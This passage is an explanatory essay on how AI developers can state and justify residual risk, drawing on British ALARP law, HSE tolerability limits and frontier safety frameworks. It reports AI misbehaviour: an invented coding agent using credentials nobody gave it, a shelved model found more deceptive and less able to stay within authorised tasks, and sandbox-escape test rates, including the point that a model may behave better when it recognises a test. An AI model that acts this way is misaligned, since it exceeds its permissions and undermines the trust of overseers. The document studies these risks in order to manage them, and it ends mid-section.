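# How AI developers should state and justify the risk that remains after mitigations

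## Residual risk and the British duty to reduce it

Residual risk is the risk that remains in an activity after the people responsible for it have put safeguards in place. Engineers and safety regulators have used the idea for decades. It now matters in AI because frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, release systems whose unwanted behaviour they have reduced but not eliminated. Each release depends on a judgement that the remaining risk is low enough.

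British safety law has a detailed method for judging how much residual risk is acceptable. Nobody may run a risk above a certain limit, and anyone who runs a risk below it must keep reducing that risk until the burden of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit. The method goes back to coal mining, and regulators now apply it to chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations.

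### Hazard, risk and what remains

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes between "hazard" and "risk", which people often use interchangeably. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its newer staff, defines a hazard as anything that can cause harm, whether an object, a property of a substance or an activity. A risk is the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm, together with the size of that harm. A likelihood of "one in a thousand" therefore does not describe a risk unless the harm is also stated. The likelihood can be a probability, a frequency such as 1,000 cases a year, or a plain word such as "negligible".

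A mitigation (also called a safeguard or a measure) is anything someone does to make harm less likely or less severe. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the stated mitigations in place. The table applies the four terms to two examples. One is water on a staircase, which comes from HSE. The other is an invented case of a coding agent (an AI system that writes and runs software by itself) that sometimes uses passwords or access keys nobody gave it for the task.

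| Term | Wet staircase | Invented coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Water on the steps | An agent that can use credentials nobody gave it |
| Risk | How likely someone is to slip, and how badly the fall would hurt them | How often the agent uses such credentials, and how much damage follows |
| Mitigation | A handrail and a warning sign | Training against the behaviour, and a monitor that can halt the agent |
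| Residual risk | The likelihood and severity of a fall with the rail and sign in place | The frequency and damage with the training and monitor in place |

A figure for residual risk means little without a list of the mitigations it depends on. If the developer of the invented agent switches off the monitor for some customers, those customers face a different residual risk, even though the model is the same.

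The handrail and the sign also leave the water in place, whereas British regulators prefer measures that remove the hazard. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for its inspectors, *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, ranks eliminating a hazard above reducing it, and reducing it above controlling it. Among controls, it ranks engineered protection above administrative rules. For the invented agent, keeping stray credentials out of its working environment would rank above telling it not to use them.

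### The Act of 1974

The duty to reduce risk comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, whose design follows the Robens Committee's 1972 review of British workplace safety. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, by the HSE official Holmes, summarises the committee's view that detailed rules and inspectors could keep increasing in number without making workplaces safe, and that the main responsibility belonged with the people who create the risks and those who work with them.

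Parliament therefore wrote broad duties. An employer owes one duty to its own staff and another to everybody else. Under section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, every employer must run its business so that people it does not employ are not exposed to risks to their health or safety, "so far as is reasonably practicable". The duty holder is the person or organisation that creates the risk and so has to control it. HSE describes this kind of law as goal-setting, because it sets what duty holders must achieve and lets them choose how. The Act can therefore cover, without amendment, a technology that nobody had thought of in 1974.

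Lawyers shorten the statutory phrase to SFAIRP. Risk specialists more often use ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", to describe the level to which duty holders must reduce risks. HSE treats the two terms as interchangeable outside formal legal drafting. Some duties have no such qualification. Holmes gives the example of legal limits on workers' radiation doses, which an employer may not exceed whatever the cost of compliance. HSE must also consent to some dangerous work before the duty holder may begin it.

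Under section 40 of the 1974 Act, an accused who claims that it was not reasonably practicable to do more must prove it. According to Liability Risk and Insurance's case digest *Defence of reasonable practicability*, prosecutors need only show a risk of injury arising from a state of affairs at work, without identifying specific breaches, and the onus then passes to the employer. ONR treats a reasonably foreseeable possibility of harm as enough, even if nobody was harmed. A convicted offender can face an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison.

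This reversal of the usual burden in criminal law met resistance as early as 1975, when an MP asked the government to move the burden back to the prosecution. Harold Walker, replying for the Department of Employment, refused, arguing that defendants would already have considered what was practicable because their duty obliged them to (Hansard, 1975). Courts later disagreed about the burden until the Court of Appeal appears to have settled the point in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002). The law firm CMS describes the case in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*.

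Walker's reasoning fits AI developers well. A developer knows which safeguards it considered, roughly what each would have cost, and why it rejected some of them. An outside critic usually knows none of this. If the critic had to prove that the developer could have done more, the rule would mostly protect developers that kept poor records.

### Risk on one scale, sacrifice on the other

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about the Coal Mines Act 1911 that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains that the Act required mine owners to secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, an underground passage that miners move along. An owner who failed to do so could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable.

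Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the amount of risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner meets the burden of proof only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

In practice, regulators apply the test to one measure at a time and weigh the part of the risk that the measure would remove. Suppose the developer of the invented coding agent could have a person approve every use of a new credential. The regulator would compare the harm this would prevent with the reviewers' wages and the delay to customers' work. The developer may decline the measure only if the wages and delay grossly outweigh the harm prevented. ONR disregards whether a duty holder can afford a measure,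 and applies the same standard to organisations of every size.

An ordinary cost-benefit analysis can give the opposite answer on the same figures. Take a measure that costs £300,000 and prevents harm valued at £200,000. The ordinary rule is to adopt a measure only if its benefit exceeds its cost, so this one fails. Under the *Edwards* test the duty holder would probably have to adopt it, since a cost of one and a half times the benefit is disproportionate but hardly grossly so. With B for the value of the harm prevented and C for the cost, the two rules are:

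- ordinary cost-benefit analysis: adopt the measure only if B > C;
- ALARP: adopt the measure unless C > D × B, where D, the disproportion factor, is greater than 1.

HSE gives no universal value for D and allows it to grow with the initial risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is obviously grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate.

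The two rules also differ in their starting point. HSE presumes that the duty holder will adopt the measure unless the duty holder can justify not doing so. When the evidence is too thin to show whether the benefit exceeds the cost, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis doesn't settle whether to adopt the measure, but ALARP requires it. Evidence about new AI systems is often this thin, so the presumption may decide more cases than the multiplier does.

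Some lawyers think the courts went too far in adding the word "gross". *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court, in *Baker v Quantum*, that called the test "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording". Nail's firm, Burges Salmon, had pressed for a change. In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent review commissioned by the prime minister, recommended replacing gross disproportion with a broader test of proportionality. *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) explains that this test would take into account the nature of the hazard, the likelihood and scale of the impact, the cost and difficulty of the measure, relevant policy, and whether the measure might stop a desirable activity. It adds that the change could affect every high-hazard industry under the 1974 Act.

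The UK government replied more cautiously in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), where ministers committed to defining gross disproportion in legislation for nuclear employers while maintaining protection for workers and the public. They hoped to finish by the end of 2026, but the wider programme has slipped. In September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were over 90 days late. HSE's and ONR's guidance still uses the gross disproportion test. A developer that claims to follow ALARP should say it means this test, because a plain proportionality test could excuse it from measures that *Edwards* would require.

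### Most cases need no calculation

HSE settles the great majority of cases by comparing a duty holder's controls with good practice, although people who read the *Edwards* test in isolation often conclude that British law demands a number for every risk. Good practice means standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law for a given kind of case. HSE arrives at these standards through discussion with employers, trade unions, suppliers and others. Where relevant good practice exists, HSE expects duty holders to follow it or show that their alternative controls the risk at least as well.

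ONR cautions that "good" practice means practice good enough to satisfy the law, which is a lower bar than "best" practice. It also cautions that good practice has no legal force of its own. A court would probably find the regulator's view persuasive, but the court decides what was reasonably practicable. Among sources of good practice, codes of practice that a regulator has formally approved carry the most weight, followed by published regulatory guidance, then documents from standards bodies and industry, and last the unwritten habits of a trade.

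In a complex case, or one that involves a new technology, existing good practice may not cover all the risks. HSE then expects the duty holder to follow whatever good practice there is, look for further measures, and compare the reduction in risk from each with the sacrifice it requires. HSE calls this deciding from first principles, and much of it relies on qualitative reasoning and professional judgement. If a measure is cheap and reduces the risk significantly, the duty holder should adopt it, and no formal analysis is needed. Formal cost-benefit analysis is for harder cases, often in high-hazard industries or with new technologies whose failures could be serious, and HSE treats the result as one consideration among several.

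ONR reduces the British test to two questions: what more could the duty holder do to reduce the risk, and why should it not do so? A frontier developer can answer both in plain prose. If its risk assessment leaves either question unanswered, the developer has not applied the test, even if the assessment contains many figures.

Frontier AI is one of the cases that need to be assessed from first principles. HSE describes benchmarks for the use of AI as still developing, and hopes to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel". Until then, a developer cannot justify its remaining risk just by showing that its safeguards match those of its rivals, because common practice among companies is weak evidence of good practice until a regulator has examined it. Novelty also calls for more caution. According to Holmes, when a hazard's likelihood is very uncertain, HSE gives more weight to how bad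 the consequences could be and requires more stringent measures as the uncertainty grows.

### Four fallacies about ALARP

HSE's guide corrects four misunderstandings. One is that ALARP means raising standards continually. Duty holders should review new controls from time to time, but they need adopt only those whose cost is not grossly disproportionate, and they may relax a control if sound evidence shows that the hazard is less dangerous than previously thought. Another is that a high standard becomes compulsory once a few employers have adopted it. Companies exceed the legal standard for their own reasons and may later return to it. A competitor's extra safeguard therefore gives an AI developer reason to consider adopting it, but does not show that the developer must.

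ALARP does not require every conceivable control either. HSE warns its staff against the temptation to keep asking for more barriers, since an inspector can insist on one only if its cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A risk reduced to ALARP can still lead to harm, and the belief that it cannot is the fallacy with the widest consequences. "ALARP does not represent zero risk," the guide states, and HSE accepts that harm will sometimes follow even when the duty holder has done everything the law requires. Only stopping the activity removes its risk entirely, and HSE notes that this is part of the reason why risk assessments feed into contingency plans. If the invented coding agent misuses a credential after release, the incident alone does not prove that its developer broke the standard, nor would a year without incidents prove compliance, because the test concerns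 which measures were reasonably practicable.

### Whether the duty binds AI developers

An AI company with staff in Great Britain owes them the ordinary duties of an employer. It is harder to say whether the company also owes the public a duty to make its models safe. HSE's guidance gives three conditions for section 3 to apply. There must be an employer or self-employed person, a risk to someone else's health or safety, and that risk must arise from the conduct of the employer's undertaking, meaning its business.

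The second condition excludes much of what frontier developers worry about. If the invented agent uses a stray credential and deletes a customer's sales records, the loss may be severe, but it doesn't endanger anyone's health or safety. If the agent disables a hospital's prescribing system, patients are in danger, and the third condition then depends on whether the risk arose from the developer's undertaking or the hospital's. HSE treats this as a question of fact, in which control over the place and conditions of work is very important but not always decisive. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon would also endanger life, so section 3 might in principle apply to a British developer that released it. HSE's statement on AI does not discuss such a case.

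Section 6 offers another route, since it covers those who design, manufacture, import or supply articles for use at work. In a written answer from before September 2022, available on the website Parallel Parliament, the government stated that the section applies to AI and machine-learning software, and that suppliers must develop tests sufficient to show that their product is safe. The answer does not bind a court and concerns safety at work, but it is the most direct official indication that the Act can apply to the maker of an AI system as well as the firm that uses it.

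Enforcement concentrates on the users of AI. HSE says it regulates AI that affects health and safety in the workplaces it polices, and AI in the design, manufacture and supply of workplace machinery, equipment and products. Employers must assess AI uses that affect workplace safety and reduce the risks, including cyber security threats, so far as is reasonably practicable. Duty holders are likewise responsible for risks in their own workplaces, according to minutes of a board meeting (HSE, 2026). According to Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health*, HSE studied about 250 cases of industrial AI and found that the four main uses were maintenance, safety management, control of equipment and plant, and monitoring of workers. HSE plans new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI. For now, it gives consumer safety lower priority where other regulators have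 responsibilities. Local authorities generally enforce the Act in offices, where most AI developers work.

The Act therefore applies to an AI developer as an employer and, in some circumstances, as a supplier. It creates no general duty to reduce the risks of a frontier model to ALARP, especially when the harm would be to data, money or computer security. A developer that adopts the standard for those risks does so voluntarily, and no inspector will question its reasoning or court require it to prove that it did all that was reasonably practicable.

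### The documents in which developers report risk

Developers set out their reasoning in four kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it assesses and what it does about them. A system card accompanies a model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a periodic assessment of the risk from the developer's models after accounting for safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

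Safety cases have a long history in British nuclear regulation. The operator of a licensed nuclear site must produce an adequate safety case, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation expects it to demonstrate that risks are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The UK government believes nuclear safety cases have become too detailed and serve mainly as tools of regulatory compliance. It wants concise, practical statements that duty holders own and understand, instead of documents that consultancies write to satisfy a regulator.

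## Deciding in advance how much risk is tolerable

Under the gross disproportion test, a duty holder can stop adding safeguards once the next one would cost far more than the risk reduction is worth. The remaining risk may still be too high to allow, so British regulators also use acceptance criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether a duty holder may take a residual risk. Setting them in advance matters because a developer that has already paid for a model and seen its test results has a strong incentive to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

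### Three regions of risk

HSE first worked out its criteria for nuclear power. It published *The tolerability of risks from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extends the same framework to the full range of hazards under the 1974 Act, and sorts risks into three regions:

- Unacceptable: HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder can bring the risk down or there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity.
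- Tolerable: people put up with the risk for the sake of benefits such as jobs or electricity. They expect the duty holder to assess the risk properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time.
- Broadly acceptable: the risk is comparable to those that people treat as trivial in daily life, and HSE seldom asks for more.

"Tolerable" is a weaker word than "acceptable". HSE calls a risk tolerable when society as a whole is willing to live with it in return for a benefit, even though some people would not agree to it.

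HSE's framework combines three principles that regulators have also used separately: a fixed limit that protects everyone equally, a comparison of costs with benefits, and a requirement for state-of-the-art controls. HSE sees a weakness in each. Fixed limits can push regulators towards unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no ceiling on risk. Requiring the best technology everywhere would force furniture makers to keep their workshops as clean as a medicines factory. In the framework, the fixed limit governs the region of highest risk, the comparison of costs with benefits matters most below that, and technical standards apply throughout.

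### Where the figures come from

HSE gives figures only for risks of death, and describes them as guidelines that people should interpret with common sense.

| Boundary | HSE's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for a worker | 1 in 1,000 a year | The most that any substantial group of workers should face for a large part of their working lives |
| Upper limit for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 a year | A tenth of the worker's limit, because others impose the risk "in the wider interest of society" |
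| Top of the broadly acceptable region | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | Tiny beside the background risk of death, about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime |
| Upper limit for an accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | The risk that ministers judged just tolerable at Canvey Island |

None of these figures came from a formula. The upper limits for individuals date from the nuclear document. HSE explains that they reflect international agreements and suit the activities that are hardest to control.

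HSE based its limit for large accidents on a judgement about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived around several hazardous industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger and, after improvements, ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. An official advisory committee later endorsed the limit for the transport of dangerous goods. HSE warns that the limit may not suit other kinds of disaster, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

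### Why meeting a limit does not end the duty

HSE observes that the upper limits "rarely bite" in practice. In 1999/2000 the risk of death at work was 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related trades, and 1 in 21,438 in construction. If the limit had been the only rule, the average farm worker's risk could have risen about thirteenfold without breaching it. A limit lenient enough for the most dangerous work is much too lenient for all other work, so most risk reduction has to come from the duty to keep reducing risk.

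The duty still applies in the broadly acceptable region, but the duty holder has less to prove there. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a guide for inspectors of major chemical sites that has since been withdrawn, called for a case-specific justification in the tolerable region, which had to be more thorough the closer the risk was to the upper limit. In the broadly acceptable region, an operator could rely on up-to-date codes and good practice, but still had to consider any obvious and cheap improvement.

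HSE also applies stricter figures to proposed developments. It advises planning authorities against most significant housing schemes near chemical plants if a hypothetical resident's risk of death would exceed 10 in a million a year, a tenth of the upper limit for the public. It does so because refusing permission costs little compared with altering what already exists. The same reasoning applies to an AI model before release, when no customer depends on it.

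### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the chance that one person, usually a hypothetical person in some fixed relation to the hazard, will die in a year. Societal risk relates the frequency of accidents to the number of people they kill. Analysts show it as an FN curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people. HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths is a single point on such a graph. To extend it to other numbers of deaths, HSE drew a line through that point on which the tolerable frequency falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises:

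F(N) = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N) = 0.01 ÷ N a year

Accidents that kill 500 or more should therefore happen no more than once in 50,000 years.

The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose an AI model created a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of a disaster killing 5,000 people in a country of 70 million. Each resident's individual risk would be about 1 in 280 million a year, far inside the broadly acceptable region. But on HSE's line, a disaster of that size should have at most a 1 in 500,000 chance of happening each year, so this one would be 25 times too likely. HSE didn't design the line for AI, but the example shows why a developer concerned with catastrophes can't rely on a limit for individuals.

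The result also depends on where the assessor draws the boundary of the activity. HSE applies its limit for large accidents to "a single major industrial activity", which it defines as one where assessors consider the risk as a whole, such as all the chemical units that one company controls on one site. Without that definition, an operator with ten storage units could assess each one separately. If each had a 1 in 20,000 chance a year of killing 50 people, every unit would be well within the limit, but the site as a whole would have a chance of about 1 in 2,000, two and a half times the limit.

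An AI developer could meet a risk limit while exceeding it in total if it applied the limit separately to each product, model version, customer or type of harm. Suppose the developer of the invented coding agent decides to tolerate at most one permanent loss of customer data a year from the agent's use of stray credentials. It sells the agent in five products and expects half a loss a year from each. Each product is within the limit, but the expected total is two or three losses a year. The developer can prevent this by stating that the limit covers all copies of the agent combined, in every product and inside the company.

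### Capability thresholds in place of limits

In 2023, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea that developers should publish policies for keeping severe risks at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve such policies. Most rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make a biological weapon.

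OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required stronger safeguards.

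Capability thresholds are attractive because developers can test for capabilities before release. But capability is only a proxy for risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). It captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out circumstances such as the threats a model will face in use, which makes it harder to justify any particular level of safeguards.

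Capability thresholds also apply before a developer counts a model's safeguards, to determine whether the model needs them, whereas HSE's limits apply to the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A developer whose model has crossed a threshold therefore still needs a rule for deciding whether its safeguards are enough. The leading frameworks address this in general terms.

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy very capable models until safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that version set stronger requirements for what the phrase means, but a critic wrote in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after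 the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again in August.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, sets out a fuller procedure. Google assesses a model's risk without safeguards, applies safeguards, and then assesses the residual risk. It may release a model that has crossed a threshold for misuse if safeguards "have brought the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level" and the model's weights are secure enough. To judge what is acceptable, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, what comparable public models already allow, and how often related harm has occurred. It acknowledges that the assessment will often be partly subjective. If a model reaches no threshold, Google treats its risk as acceptable. In HSE's lowest region, by contrast, the duty to take reasonably practicable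 measures still applies.

Anthropic has moved away from a fixed standard for its own models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy specified the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each capability level, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Under the recommendations, developers should make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold. One such argument is that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet that particular standard but does not guarantee it.

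Vague wording can still be workable. The British legal phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" is no more precise than "sufficiently minimize", but it has acquired a meaning because judges have interpreted it since 1949 and regulators have published guidance on it. Each AI developer, by contrast, interprets its own framework.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) measured how far twelve frameworks fall short of risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

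The scores for risk tolerance, meaning the maximum risk a company will accept, were lower still. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

Some companies had specified a severity of harm but not the probability of it that they would accept. For misuse, xAI set the level at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. None of the twelve companies combined severity with probability or documented how it had set its tolerance.

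These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a developer may be more or less careful in practice. The raters, from the nonprofit SaferAI, acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and they had helped one of the companies, G42, write its framework. Anthropic and Google have since published new versions of their frameworks, but the finding about probability still holds for the passages quoted above, since "an acceptable level" and "a strong argument" contain no figure.

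### Acceptance criteria in European rules

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, a developer compares its assessment of each large-scale risk with a set of risk tiers and evaluates how well its safeguards work. According to METR's (2025) summary, the developer may proceed with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable. Developers still set the standard they have to meet, because they define their own tiers, mainly in terms of capabilities.

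The code also requires a safety margin that reflects how uncertain the assessment is. The margin allows for tests that miss something, capabilities that improve after testing, and safeguards that work less well than expected. Suppose the developer of the invented agent estimates 0.9 permanent losses a year against its limit of one. If that estimate is even slightly too low, the agent could exceed the limit. With a safety margin of a factor of two, the developer could release the agent only if the estimate were 0.5 or less. Google similarly uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to show when a model is nearing a critical capability, before it gets there.

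Article 9(5) of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. Providers must ensure that both the residual risk from each hazard and the system's overall residual risk are acceptable. Judging the overall risk helps prevent a provider from splitting a system's risk into parts that each look harmless. The Act leaves open what makes a risk acceptable, as van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment*.

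### Three conditions for acceptable misalignment

Van Lier and colleagues propose an answer of their own. They argue that no method can fully align an autonomous system with human values, partly because people disagree about values and change them, so some misbehaviour will always remain. A developer that simply maximises alignment may still end up with a risk that society would reject. They consider the remaining risk acceptable only if it meets three conditions:

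- Limited: there are credible bounds on the harm. Likelihood and severity both count, and so do the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small risks could add up.
- Justified: the developer can defend the risk in public, including who bears it, who had the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress.
- Modifiable: the developer can revise the judgement when circumstances change.

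Under the first condition, a catastrophic or irreversible harm is not tolerable just because it is unlikely, while a fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if people can contain and repair it. For the hypothetical coding agent, the developer would treat deleting a backed-up file quite differently from deleting the only copy.

The second condition covers harm to people who did not agree to the risk, which a numerical limit can miss. If a hospital buys the invented agent and the agent damages the hospital's records, the patients bear much of the harm, although only the hospital agreed to the risk. HSE addresses the same concern by setting a stricter limit for the public than for workers.

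These conditions are less useful for deciding a close case, because van Lier and colleagues do not say how limited a risk must be. They also developed the conditions for robots that keep learning after deployment, and left systems based on language models to future work. A developer could use the conditions as a checklist, but would still need to set a limit on risk.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a developer's internal standard can stop a release. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that the company dropped a launch planned for October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI acknowledged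 in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's standard had force, because the company gave up a launch over it. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the standard was. The 2025 framework describes how a safely aligned model should behave, but Stelling and colleagues found no measurable thresholds in that description. Readers therefore cannot work out how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, met the same standard. Publishing the criterion before the tests would have settled both questions.

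OpenAI has begun to argue for earlier checks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

### Who should set the limit

Developers know better than governments what their models can do and how their safeguards fail, and they can revise a limit within weeks. A government that sets a limit without this knowledge could choose badly, and a lax official limit would give every developer an excuse to do no more than it requires.

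The argument for letting the state decide how much risk is tolerable is that society bears the risk. HSE defines tolerability as society's willingness to live with a risk, and a company can't declare that willingness on society's behalf. Ministers who answered to Parliament judged the risk at Canvey Island. AI developers, by contrast, profit from the activity whose risk they are judging, and Stelling and colleagues found that almost none described seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept. A commentary on Google's latest framework, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, also concludes that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

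Some developers now ask for outside rules. Anthropic thinks third parties should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI urges governments to enact safety and security requirements, and in November it proposed a starting point for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future*.

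The British division of labour suits AI well. The state sets the upper limit, and the duty holder must show that it meets the limit and then reduce the risk further. No government has set such a limit for frontier models, so for now a developer has to set its own. It can make up for some of the missing legitimacy by publishing the limit before testing begins, explaining the reasoning behind it, and consulting people who would bear the risk. Ziosi and colleagues mention panels of affected groups as one proposal for such consultation.

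### Whether the limit can be a number

Other industries set numerical limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose something comparable for AI in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. For example, a limit might cap how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies use risk limits to decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for decisions. They think regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

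The main objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can yet check whether a model meets a very low one. On HSE's line, a disaster that killed 1,000 people would be tolerable only if its probability were no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. A developer could adopt that limit, but frontier AI has no long accident record to compare it with, and each new model differs from the last. An estimate of one in a million might be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A limit would still oblige the developer to state its estimate and reasoning, which critics could then challenge, but readers might mistake the estimate for a measurement.

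HSE faced similar ignorance about most hazardous chemicals. Scientists could not relate exposure at work to a probability of illness, so HSE limited the concentration in the air, which employers could measure. If a serious hazard had no known safe level, HSE set the maximum at the level that was reasonably practicable in the activity where control was hardest, and required employers to go as far below it as they reasonably could. HSE also places an activity in the unacceptable region, without a numerical estimate of its risk, if nobody can find a control they trust to work. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen, on those grounds in 1967.

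AI developers could follow both examples. For catastrophic risks, a developer could commit to halting work if it can't identify safeguards that independent experts would trust, whatever probability of catastrophe it estimates itself. Developers can already set numerical limits for misbehaviour that is frequent and countable. The developer of the invented agent could set a maximum rate for the use of stray credentials, as HSE set maximum concentrations for chemicals, that is low enough to keep permanent losses below one a year across all five products.

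## Measuring how often the misbehaviour still occurs

A maximum rate of misbehaviour is useful only if the developer can check whether its model stays below that rate. The misbehaviour rate is how often a defined unwanted action occurs per task, attempt or other stated unit. Developers usually estimate it from a few thousand tests, but the product may handle millions of tasks a day, so a small error in the estimate can mean hundreds more incidents than expected.

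### Defining what to count

Before testing, a developer should decide which action to count, per what unit, in which version of the model, in what setting, and with which safeguards on. The developer in the invented coding-agent example counts tasks in which the agent uses a credential that nobody gave it for that task. The developer tests the version it plans to release, which has been trained against this behaviour, on ordinary coding work. It turns the monitor off so that it can count every event the monitor would later have a chance to stop.

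The choice of action alone can change a rate by a factor of ten or more. Anthropic tests whether its Claude models stay inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and the older Mythos 5 in 39% (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

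*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Anthropic's test, which gives a model a routine task in a sandbox with a known weakness and places something outside the sandbox that would help finish the task. The Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) lists three measures. For Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models, the rate is 21–32% if any attempt to reach outside counts, and 0.6–1.6% if the model must also use what it finds there without reasonable authorisation. The 3.1% appears to belong to the measure in between, which counts any use of outside resources. Anthropic could truthfully describe the same model's behaviour with any of the three figures.

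These rates apply only when the sandbox has a hole and there is something tempting beyond it, so they don't measure how often the misbehaviour occurs in ordinary work. If one real task in 1,000 met those conditions, a rate of 3.1% per scenario would mean about 3 events per 100,000 tasks. Nobody has published how often real tasks do meet them, and 杨 reports Anthropic's warning that the results are not real-world probabilities.

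Comparisons between models on the same test are more informative. A fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, although a model that recognises the test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to show a difference between the models, since it amounts to three or four cases if each model ran all of the roughly 1,700 scenarios.

Like residual risk, a misbehaviour rate depends on which safeguards are on. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products share the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic ran the sandbox test without the safeguards its products normally have, so the results describe the model rather than what a customer would experience.

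### Per attempt, per person, per task

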